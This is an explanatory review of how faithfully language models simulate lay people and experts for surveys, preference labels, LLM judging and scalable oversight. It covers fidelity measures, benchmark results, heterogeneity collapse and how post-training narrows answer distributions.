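# Can language models simulate experts as faithfully as lay people? Evidence for preference data, oversight and evaluation

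## What does it mean to simulate a person with a language model, and how is success measured?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People of many ages, trades and opinions wrote that text, so the model can produce the answer that a certain kind of person might give. A researcher describes someone to the model (a retired nurse in Ohio, a ten-year-old in Oslo), asks a question, and records the reply as that person's. In an influential early study from 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a model short backstories of real survey participants. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), they reported that the model's answers reproduced how different subgroups had responded.

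The practice has since spread from opinion surveys to AI development, where models now stand in for the people who rate, test and supervise other models. In this work, it matters a good deal who is being simulated. For example, a lawyer and a client read the same contract differently, and a model simulating both may reproduce that difference or give roughly the same plausible reading twice.

### Simulated people and their uses

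A *persona prompt* is the text that tells the model whom to simulate. A model answering under that prompt is a *simulated respondent*, and a set of simulated respondents is a *silicon sample*. Persona prompts can be short. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told models to simulate a fifth-grade student in Norway and answer "as a typical 10-11 year old student would". Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, used longer prompts to simulate professional philosophers, giving each one's university, place and year of doctorate, up to five specialisations and up to eight further interests. A *digital twin* simulates one real person, using a prompt that contains their earlier survey answers, interview transcripts or similar material.

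Simulated participants appeal to researchers mostly because they save money and time. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes them as cheap and nearly instantaneous. It also lists hopes that researchers could reach elites and small minorities who seldom take part in studies, and could use longer questionnaires, since a model does not tire. The research firms Toluna and Qualtrics already sell synthetic panels that draw on real respondents' data, according to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026).

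Human judgments are even harder to collect from experts because experts are scarce. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes preliminary tests of language models as graders for an AI dental hygiene coach. The tests could rule out some graders but could not show whether any graded correctly. Checking correctness requires a human expert, and the plan is to have the expert grade only a small pool of replies because grading many would be a heavy burden.

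AI developers also want stand-ins for people, because they use human judgments in training. They first train a *base model* only to predict text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, at which point it is called a *post-trained model*. Human judgment enters mainly at this later stage, as *preference labels*, which record which of two replies a person likes better. For example, a user asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. One reply says to go ahead, the other advises calling the doctor first, and an annotator marks the second as better. A *reward model* learns from many such labels to score any reply, so for a new question about chest pain it should score "see a doctor today" above "it is probably nothing". Developers then adjust the assistant until its replies earn high scores. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expert Evaluation and the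 Limits of Human Feedback* that this procedure assumes aggregated human judgments give a valid signal, and that researchers rarely test this assumption. When a model supplies the labels instead of a person, the result is *synthetic preference data*.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or compares outputs, with or without a persona prompt. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) used four LLM judges to sort the errors of simulated schoolchildren into categories. At least three of the four agreed in 78% of cases. A human checked 30 of those cases and chose the same category as the majority 93% of the time. The researchers sorted the remaining 22% by hand.

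*Scalable oversight* methods help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. A second AI might point out flaws to the judge, or two strong models might debate the code in front of the judge. The agenda describes human raters as having limited attention, biases and gaps in their reasoning, all of which can enter the training signal. If researchers test such a method on a *simulated overseer*, a model that stands in for the human supervisor, the model needs to have those failings too, because an overseer that never missed a bug would make almost any method look safe.

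### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely simulated answers match those of the people simulated, whether or not those people are right. *Accuracy* is how often an answer is correct. A model can be less faithful because it is more accurate than the people it simulates. Balog and Bakken used a reading test with more than 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils in the half of the data used for evaluation answered 68.7% of questions correctly, while six models given the fifth-grader prompt scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. The models simulated the pupils worse than a program that guessed at random. That program got only 37.8% right, but its scores were more spread out, and their distribution was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

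Xu and colleagues use the term *competence leakage* for when a simulated novice shows knowledge or reasoning that the assigned person lacks. For example, if a simulated third-grader's profile includes a mistaken way of subtracting, the simulation fails when the student subtracts correctly.

Whether a developer needs accuracy or fidelity depends on the task. Marking a mathematics exam correctly requires accuracy, and there is no need to reproduce a teacher's mistakes. Predicting whether patients will understand a leaflet requires fidelity, including to their misunderstandings. Matters of opinion may have no correct answer, in which case only fidelity can be measured. The two properties are easy to confuse in simulated experts because experts are often right, so accurate answers are often faithful too. But physicians sometimes miss diagnoses, so a simulated physician who never misses one may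 be a very useful tool but is not a guide to what physicians would say.

Artificially lowering the model's accuracy does not help either. Balog and Bakken changed randomly chosen correct answers to wrong ones until the model's average score matched the pupils'. The questions that were hard for this simulated class were almost unrelated to those that were hard for real pupils, because children's mistakes cluster on particular questions, while random changes spread mistakes evenly.

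### What makes up expertise

A language model told to "answer as an experienced cardiologist" has to reproduce at least three things: what cardiologists know, which criteria they apply, and how much they disagree.

Knowledge is the most obvious of these and the easiest to test, because exams exist for it. A simulated cardiologist must be able to interpret a heart tracing, a skill that a simulated patient must lack.

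Criteria are the standards a person uses to judge an answer once the facts are known. Two people can understand a reply equally well and still rank it differently, because one cares most about completeness and the other about whether a frightened reader could follow it. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) reflects this distinction by defining the fidelity of an automated legal evaluation as how closely it matches the way legal experts assess quality. A high bar exam score would not show that a model assesses quality as those experts do.

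People easily forget that simulating experts includes simulating their disagreements, perhaps because the word "expert" suggests a settled verdict. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to mental health questions on eight factors, using a shared rubric. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in the ratings come from the replies and near 0 when they come from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the patient engaged, and the third stressed cultural context, so the disagreement came from their criteria rather than carelessness. Three psychiatrists cannot show how the whole profession divides,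 and the researchers present the study only as proof that such disagreement exists. But this disagreement is still a problem for replacing the three with one simulated psychiatrist, because the average of their ratings may be a position that none of them holds.

### The measures

No single number measures fidelity. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three measures: how well a simulation matches the distribution of real answers, how well it matches the relationships among variables, and how well each simulated respondent matches the real person it represents. The paper tested six ways of simulating a South Korean survey on COVID-19 misinformation. A prompt containing five real respondents as examples ranked second at reproducing how well the population told true claims from false ones, but it got the direction right for only 7 of 12 correlations between that ability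 and respondents' other characteristics.

The simplest measure is the **error in the mean**:

error = simulated mean − real mean

For the best-scoring model in the Norwegian test, this was 0.985 − 0.687, or about 30 percentage points. A simulation can also get the mean answers wrong and still rank the questions correctly by mean answer. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a test with preregistered hypotheses, simulated and real mean answers to 22 candidate questions had a rank correlation of 0.71. The simulated respondents also agreed with one another more than people did, which comparing means cannot show.

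The **variance ratio** can:

variance ratio = variance of simulated answers / variance of real answers

One measure of success is the variance of simulated people's answers divided by the variance of real people's answers. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones, and a ratio far below 1 is called *heterogeneity collapse*. Shi and Haupt compared 277 philosophers with simulated versions of them, on answers coded from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The average variance per question was 0.062 for the humans and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the seven models, so the ratio ranged from about 0.42 to 0.69.

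**Jensen–Shannon divergence** (JSD) compares whole distributions. Let P(i) be the share of real people who choose option i, Q(i) the simulated share, and M the midpoint of the two, M(i) = ½(P(i) + Q(i)). Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i))

The sum runs over all options. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the shares in P differ more from those in M. With base-2 logarithms, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no option.

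The **correlation between answers to different questions** shows whether simulated people hold views that go together as real people's views do. For every pair of questions j and k one computes, across respondents,

r(j,k) = Cov(answers to j, answers to k) / (SD of j × SD of k)

where Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. One does this for the real sample and again for the simulated one, and then compares the two tables of correlations. Among the human philosophers, those who thought the mind physical also tended towards atheism (r about 0.52). A simulation could have the right share of physicalists and the right share of atheists and still assign the two views to the wrong people.

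None of these measures, computed on one group or on everybody together, tests whether experts differ from lay people as they should. The *expert–lay gap* is the difference between the two groups' average judgments on the same items, and **gap recovery** is the share of it that a simulation reproduces:

G = (simulated expert mean − simulated lay mean) / (real expert mean − real lay mean)

G is 1 when the simulated gap is the same size as the real one, 0 when the simulated groups do not differ, above 1 when the simulation exaggerates the gap, and negative when it reverses the gap. The ratio means little when the real gap is close to zero, because a tiny error in the denominator can then change it greatly. Wang and colleagues use a ratio of the same form for demographic groups, and they count a real difference only if it is at least five percentage points and statistically distinguishable from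 zero. The median ratio in their two US surveys was 0.21, meaning that simulated groups typically differed about a fifth as much as real ones.

G should be reported alongside the error in the mean. If real experts favour an answer 70% of the time and real lay people 40%, a simulation that gives 90% and 60% has a perfect G because the gap is still 30 points, but it is 20 points too high for both groups. For this reason, *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* argues for checking both the group means and the difference between them.

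### An average that hides the gap

Suppose experts prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time and lay people prefer it 40% of the time. A developer simulates equal numbers of each group and gets 57% for the experts and 54% for the lay people.

| | Real | Simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who prefer A | 70% | 57% | −13 points |
| Lay people who prefer A | 40% | 54% | +14 points |
| Both groups pooled | 55% | 55.5% | +0.5 points |
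| Expert–lay gap | 30 points | 3 points | −27 points |

The simulation loses nine tenths of the difference between experts and lay people (G = 3/30 = 0.10). It also changes the lay group's majority preference from B to A. A developer who looks only at the pooled rate would miss both errors, because that rate is off by just half a point.

The pooled figure is accurate only because the sample has equal numbers of experts and lay people. The simulation understates the experts' rate by 13 points and overstates the lay people's by 14, so the two errors nearly cancel. With one expert for every nine lay people, the same simulation would give a pooled rate of 54.3% when the real rate was 43%, an error of 11.3 points.

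The other measures barely show the problem. On a question with two options, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who choose A, so the pooled variance ratio is 0.998. JSD is 0.013 for the experts and 0.014 for the lay people, on a scale from 0 to 1. These low values are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because even quite large disagreements between groups produce a small JSD. The JSD between the real experts and the real lay people is only 0.067.

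Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found the same thing in real data. They removed all national differences from human answers to the World Values Survey by moving each of six countries to the common average. The resulting JSD was 9.3% of the error that language models typically make on those questions, so a ranking of simulators by JSD would hardly reflect such a loss. The prompting method with the lowest JSD in six of their eight comparisons also reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight, keeping between 14% and 59% of the real divergence.

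*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) instead measures a simulation by the number of real respondents whose answers would be equally informative. For twenty subgroups, using the survey's overall result as the prediction for every group was worth 15 real members of the group. This method has a gap recovery of zero by construction. Eleven GPT and Claude models, prompted for each subgroup without any survey results, were worth between 6 (GPT-6 Luna) and 27 (Claude Fable 5.2) real members. A method that ignores group differences can therefore score higher than a current model that tries to predict them, so a respectable overall score is poor evidence that a simulator can tell groups apart.

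### The human ceiling

It would be unfair to expect a simulation to match a sample of people more closely than a second sample of people would. Researchers therefore estimate a *human ceiling* by splitting the real sample into two halves, treating one half as the simulation, and computing the same measures on it. Any error that remains comes from chance differences in who was placed in each half.

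Balog and Bakken split their pupils into two halves by classroom, so that children with the same teacher stayed together. The halves averaged 66.1% and 68.7%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between their score distributions was 0.006, and the difficulty of individual questions correlated at 0.895 across the halves. The models' JSDs, 0.634 to 0.773, are about a hundred times as large. A simulator whose question difficulties correlated with the pupils' at 0.89 would have no room to improve on that measure, because the two halves of pupils match each other only about that closely.

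Half a sample is noisier than the full sample, so the correlation between halves understates the full sample's reliability. The usual remedy is the Spearman–Brown correction, r_full = 2r_half / (1 + r_half), which raises a correlation of 0.86 between halves to 0.92. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how people and models explain abstract words, averages the correlation over 1,000 random splits of about 30 raters per word, then applies the correction to get a ceiling of 0.924.

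Small expert samples make these measurements less precise. In the example above, with 50 real experts and 50 real lay people, the 30-point gap would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 49 points. For a simulated gap of 3 points, G would then fall between 0.06 and 0.26. That range is wide but still enough to reject the simulation. Researchers can also use the same few human answers to correct simulated estimates statistically, which Hullman and colleagues distinguish from merely checking that a simulation looks close enough.

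The natural ceiling on a digital twin's accuracy is the person's own consistency. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 Americans who answered the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The participants' digital twins predicted their answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them. For example, if a person repeats 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 68% scores 85%.

The ceiling for a simulated judge is usually the rate at which experts agree with each other, but a simulation can appear to exceed it. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. An LLM judge matched individual experts' verdicts 68% of the time, while the experts matched one another only 58% of the time. A judge can get such a result by always giving the majority's answer, which reproduces none of the experts' disagreement. If 70% of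 experts prefer report A, two experts picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random expert 70% of the time.

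## Do simulated members of the public differ from one another as real ones do?

Most of the evidence on simulated respondents concerns the general public, because national surveys supply thousands of real answers for comparison. The earliest results looked very good. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues compared simulated respondents from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The simulated respondents' average probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% in the survey, according to *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

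A year later James Bisbee and colleagues used the same survey to ask how warmly simulated respondents felt towards various groups. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, but this is a lenient test, since about two thirds of individuals usually fall that close to the average. When the researchers related the ratings to traits such as age, race and party, as political scientists routinely do, the simulated data often led to different conclusions from the human data. Suchecki and Florès (2026) note in *Answering the persona, not the person* that the answers also varied too little and changed with the wording and date of the prompt.

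*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to nine models, all now long obsolete, and compared their answers with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Without an assigned persona, the models were about as far from the public on most topics as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The post-trained models leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and one gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's, but it still represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

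### SimBench

These studies used different questions, models and measures, so it was hard to judge how well models simulate people in general. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by converting 20 datasets into one format. The data come from more than 130 countries and include opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires, ratings of jokes and factual quizzes. The model receives a question and a description of the people who answered it, then predicts what share of them chose each option.

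The score starts from the **total variation distance** (TVD), which is the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

Here P holds the real shares, Q the predicted shares, and U equal shares for all options. A perfect prediction scores 100, a prediction no better than equal shares scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose 70% of people choose A, 20% choose B and 10% choose C. Equal shares would misplace 36.7% of them. A model that predicts 50%, 30% and 20% misplaces 20%, so it scores about 45. (In practice Hu and colleagues average the denominator over each dataset, because it would be zero for a question on which people split evenly.)

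The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.80, slightly worse than the prediction in this example. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and is now several generations old. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, so a current model may well do better. Extra reasoning before the answer lowered Claude's score to 39.46.

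Scores also vary widely around the average from task to task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on US opinion polls but 5.5 on choices between gambles and −19.2 on ratings of jokes. It scored 70.7 on one set of moral dilemmas and −38.2 on another. Good results on opinion polls therefore give a developer little reason to trust a simulator on choices.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They sorted questions by how much people disagreed, using normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Post-training raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Above that, post-training lowered scores. The correlation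 between disagreement and benefit was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, and single questions will scatter more.

The researchers argue that a base model learns to spread its predictions over everything people write, while post-training rewards the single best reply. Concentrating on one reply works well only when people agree. In a statistical decomposition, the narrower predictions lowered scores by 1.74 points on average, while the other effects of post-training, probably better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46. Post-trained models are therefore the better simulators overall, but their weakness is on questions that divide people, which are often the ones worth a survey. The researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer options but asked post-trained models to write out percentages, so part of the difference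 may come from the method.

Writing out percentages is also easier than simulating people. A model may correctly write "70% A, 30% B" and still pick A every time it answers as an individual. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models described a group's answers better than they simulated them. SimBench scores may therefore overstate how well silicon samples reproduce human answers.

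In a second part of SimBench, models predict the answers of a group that shares one trait, such as an age range. All five leading models scored 1.27 to 4.61 points lower on these groups than on the whole population answering the same questions. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.91 points), then by politics (4.97), and smaller for education (2.55) and gender (1.24). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on an ordinary question is probably smaller.

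Across eight models, simulation ability as measured by SimBench correlated at 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, but at only 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.939 is wide, from about 0.69 to 0.99. The finding is still plausible, since a model with broad knowledge also has more information about how people think and vote. But such a model isn't necessarily better at answering as someone who lacks that knowledge.

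### How opinions and tastes fit together

Real people's opinions fit together loosely. For example, someone may want stricter gun laws and also oppose abortion. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 attitude questions. One measure was how much of the variation in answers a single dimension explains. When it explains a lot, a person's position on one scale, such as left to right, is enough to guess many of their other answers. Simulated people's answers were substantially easier to predict from one another than real people's. The models exaggerated the main dimension and lost the weaker patterns that cut across it.

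Barrie and Cerina then held the persona's demographic traits constant. This weakened the links between simulated beliefs far more than the links between real ones, which suggests that the simulated links came from the persona. A model told that someone is a rural, religious 60-year-old seems to derive many answers from those few facts. Two real people who fit that description still differ, and each person's opinions are connected in ways the description doesn't capture.

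Over-consistency matters for comparisons between experts and lay people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* recounts the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens' beliefs are only weakly organised and that ideological consistency is mainly a trait of the politically engaged. If Converse was right, an over-consistent simulated sample resembles political enthusiasts and is least accurate for ordinary citizens. The same paper cites a study in which neither persona prompts nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, and another in which a conventional statistical model, without a language model, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

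Simulated tastes in music were further from reality. Ma and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for each of 9,249 people in a 2012 US survey on the arts, based on their age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home. They ran each prompt 60 times, divided among GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents. Each reported which of 17 genres they liked. Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, while simulated people liked between 40% and 46%, depending on the model. Among real respondents, 19% liked folk music, compared with 82% of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

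The simulated people's tastes also went together in the wrong combinations. For each of the 136 pairs of genres, Ma and colleagues computed how strongly liking one goes with liking the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. For blues and classic rock, the value was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 among simulated people. For hip-hop and bluegrass, it was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 among simulated people. Across all pairs, the real and simulated values correlated at 0.06. Their averages were nearly equal, at 0.264 and 0.247, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have missed the mismatch.

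The study also estimated how liking a genre varies with gender, race, age and income when the other traits are held equal. The table gives some of these differences in percentage points, with the gap recovery they imply.

| Difference in the share who like the genre | Real | Simulated | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men, Broadway musicals | +10.7 | +56.0 | 5.2 |
| Women minus men, country | +5.4 | +0.8 | 0.15 |
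| White minus non-white, country | +20.2 | +43.1 | 2.1 |
| White minus non-white, gospel | −12.9 | −6.1 | 0.47 |
| White minus non-white, pop | +7.5 | −16.5 | −2.2 |

Many of the errors look like stereotypes. The models greatly exaggerated women's liking for musicals and showed almost none of their liking for country music. They also tied classical music and jazz to high incomes, a link that had almost vanished among the real respondents. Ma and colleagues suspect, though their study cannot test it, that internet text contains many claims that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but few records of what people actually listen to.

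The simulated groups that Wang and colleagues examined typically differed too little, but here some gaps are five times too large and others are in the wrong direction. No single multiplier could correct these errors, and without human data nobody would know which gaps to enlarge or shrink.

### Where simulation works

Some results are also strongly positive, mostly for averages over a whole population. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments, which typically show people different messages and compare their average responses. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*,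 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not merely reproducing results from that data.

The simulated effect sizes were less accurate. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that they were about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign manager could use such a simulation to choose the better of two messages, but not to judge whether it is worth paying for.

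Simulations also succeed less often when an effect depends on another factor. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. An example of a main effect is that a warning label makes people more cautious, while an interaction would be that the label makes lay people more cautious but has no effect on pharmacists. Any claim that experts and lay people respond differently describes an interaction.

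Suchecki and Florès summarise a study in which PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive compared simulated customers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. The simulated customers described their reactions in their own words, and software converted the text into ratings by comparing it with reference statements. The simulation's ranking of products by purchase intent reached about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer twice, and the spread of ratings was realistic. This is useful to a company choosing between products, but it concerns average customers and does not show whether the simulation can tell one kind of customer from another.

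*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence on subgroup differences. Six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, received the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and predicted each person's life satisfaction. With each step up a ten-step income scale, satisfaction rose by 0.217 points among the real respondents and by 0.239 to 0.284 points in the models' predictions. The gap recovery, or predicted difference divided by real difference, was therefore about 1.1 to 1.3.

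The models' predictions varied much too little within income groups. The standard deviation was 24% below the human level for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 53% to 60% below for the other five models, giving variance ratios of roughly 0.16 to 0.57. But the models were largely right about which income groups vary most. The poorest group's standard deviation was 45% above the average for all income groups in the human data and 58% above it in Claude Sonnet 5's predictions. Powdthavee's tests still rejected an exact match for all six models. These results are much better than those for music, perhaps partly because the profiles included attitudes as well as demographic facts and because the relation between money and happiness is well documented.

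Simulations have matched individuals poorly. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies in which digital twins' answers correlated with those of their real counterparts at about 0.2 on average. In another study they cite, adding the country's name to the prompt raised the correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the match with individuals stayed negligible. A simulation's accuracy on countries was unrelated to its accuracy on individuals.

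### Why good averages can hide missing differences

Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation that fits both the successes and the failures. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the people's own. Among the real people, the profile explained 19% of the variance in answers, so most of the variation was between people with the same profile. In the simulated samples, the profile explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance.

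Their figures also imply how much the answers of simulated people with the same profile still varied. The table sets the total variance of the human answers to 1.

| | Explained by profile | Left within profiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Simulated members of the public do differ from one another, but mainly between profiles. In Gemini's simulated population, people with the same profile vary only a third as much as they should. Exaggerated differences between profiles make up for most of this shortfall, which is why the overall variance ratio is still 0.89.

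A model that gives the typical answer for each type of person can predict averages well. It can even predict individuals' answers reasonably well, given how little the profile explains. The simulated answers correlated with the matched person's at 0.28 and 0.26, while the best possible prediction from the profile would have reached only 0.44. But a sample of simulated answers lacks most of the disagreement found among real people within each group.

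Good results across many questions or products can also hide missing differences *between* groups. Questions usually differ from one another far more than groups differ on the same question. Suppose the share of the public that agrees varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, while a particular group departs from the public by a standard deviation of 5 points, unrelated to how popular the answer is. A simulator that ignores the group and always gives the public's average will correlate with the group's real answers at

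20 / √(20² + 5²) = 0.97

and its gap recovery is zero. A high correlation within every subgroup is therefore compatible with a simulation in which the subgroups are identical. For the same reason, SimBench's loss of 2.55 points for groups defined by education is not evidence that the models got the differences between those groups roughly right.

National averages are even less informative about experts, because experts are such a small share of the population. If health professionals make up 2% of a sample and the simulation misses their average answer by 30 points, the national average moves by 0.6 points. Sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people is up to about 3 points either way. A simulator could therefore answer for every nurse and physician as if they had no medical training, and a comparison of national averages would not reveal it.

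## Why do simulated respondents become too alike, and what reduces it?

Simulated members of the public who share a profile give answers that are too similar, while the differences between profiles are too large on some questions and too small on others. Two mechanisms could produce this pattern. A persona prompt describes only part of a person, and a model that fills in the rest with the typical answer removes most of the variation. Post-training can also concentrate a model's answers on the most common ones, whatever the prompt contains.

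### The variation a persona leaves out

Let Y be a person's answer and P the persona, meaning all the information about that person in the prompt. The variance of the answers has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|P)] + Var(E[Y|P])

The first term is the average variance among people who share a persona, and the second is the variance of the personas' average answers. They add up to the total variance because each person's difference from the overall mean is their difference from their persona's average plus that average's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the differences within each persona cancel out.

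If a model always returns the persona's average answer, its answers don't vary among respondents who share a persona. If the persona explains 10% of the variance among real people, the simulated variance is 10% of the real variance. On a scale from 0 to 10, where real answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the simulated ones would have one of about 0.8.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this kind of respondent an "average persona" in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. In a game where players choose numbers, GPT-4 and people both favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose other numbers far less often than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies Wu and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half checked the variance, and most of those that did found it too low.

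Many questions make respondents pick an option, so the typical answer is the most common one rather than an average. Giving that answer for every simulated person in a group can exaggerate or erase differences between groups. Suppose 60% of experts and 40% of lay people choose A over B. All the simulated experts and none of the simulated lay people would then choose A, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. But if 90% of experts and 80% of lay people choose A, every simulated person chooses it and the gap disappears.

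Suchecki and Florès found both too much and too little variation in their European data. On whether children should learn obedience, the differences between simulated profiles alone produced 1.2 times the total variance among real people. On interest in politics, simulated answers hardly varied, because 89% of GPT-5-mini's respondents were "quite interested", compared with 33% of real ones.

The models also relied heavily on whichever part of the profile was closest in meaning to the question. One question was about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, and the profile included how much the person valued caring for nature. That entry accounted for 62% of the profile's influence on GPT-5-mini's answers but only 25% among real people, for whom the country they lived in mattered more. This looks like stereotyping, because the model infers much more from a single fact than the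 human data support.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly with the same profile restores little of the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 of the profiles three times each. The variance between its answers for the same profile was only 12% of the variance among real people that the profile leaves unexplained.

### Why a model would give the typical answer

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) offers two explanations for why simulated respondents become too alike. The *biased sample hypothesis* is that a model learns a skewed picture of public opinion because some groups publish far more text than others. The *accuracy optimization hypothesis* is that training rewards a model for matching the user's view, so the best strategy is to always give the most common opinion.

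The proof is short. Suppose a share p of people hold the first of two opinions, and the model gives that opinion with probability q. The chance of matching a randomly chosen person is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If p is above one half, this rises with q, so the best choice is q = 1. For the same reason, an LLM judge that always gives the majority's verdict can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another.

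Whether this applies to language models depends on what their training rewards. Li and colleagues treat accuracy and likelihood together, but different predictions maximize each. A base model is trained to maximize the log-probability of text that people wrote. Its average score on the same example is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q = p, so a well-trained base model should reproduce the real split between the two opinions. The argument fits post-training better, because developers then reward the single reply that raters prefer.

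Li and colleagues compared answers from GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models with Americans' answers on abortion and unauthorized immigration, and found that the models severely underrepresented minority opinions. Both hypotheses predict this result. Both can be true, because skewed text may determine which opinion a model treats as the most common.

### How post-training can sharpen a distribution

Post-training usually adjusts a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. Let π(y) be the probability of reply y, π_ref(y) its probability under the starting model, and r(y) its reward. The training maximizes

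J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant λ. At the maximum, every reply satisfies

r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the result that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

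The effect on diversity depends on what the reward favours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters systematically prefer familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. Familiar text is roughly text to which the starting model already gives a high probability. For replies that are otherwise equally good, a simple way to write the bias is r(y) = α log π_ref(y), where α is its strength. Substituting this into the formula gives

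π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

Any exponent above 1 makes common answers more common. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and a 60/40 split becomes 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77, or 77/23. Smaller minorities shrink by a much larger proportion. A 90/10 split becomes 99.9/0.1, so a silicon sample of 1,000 would contain one or two respondents with the minority view instead of 100.

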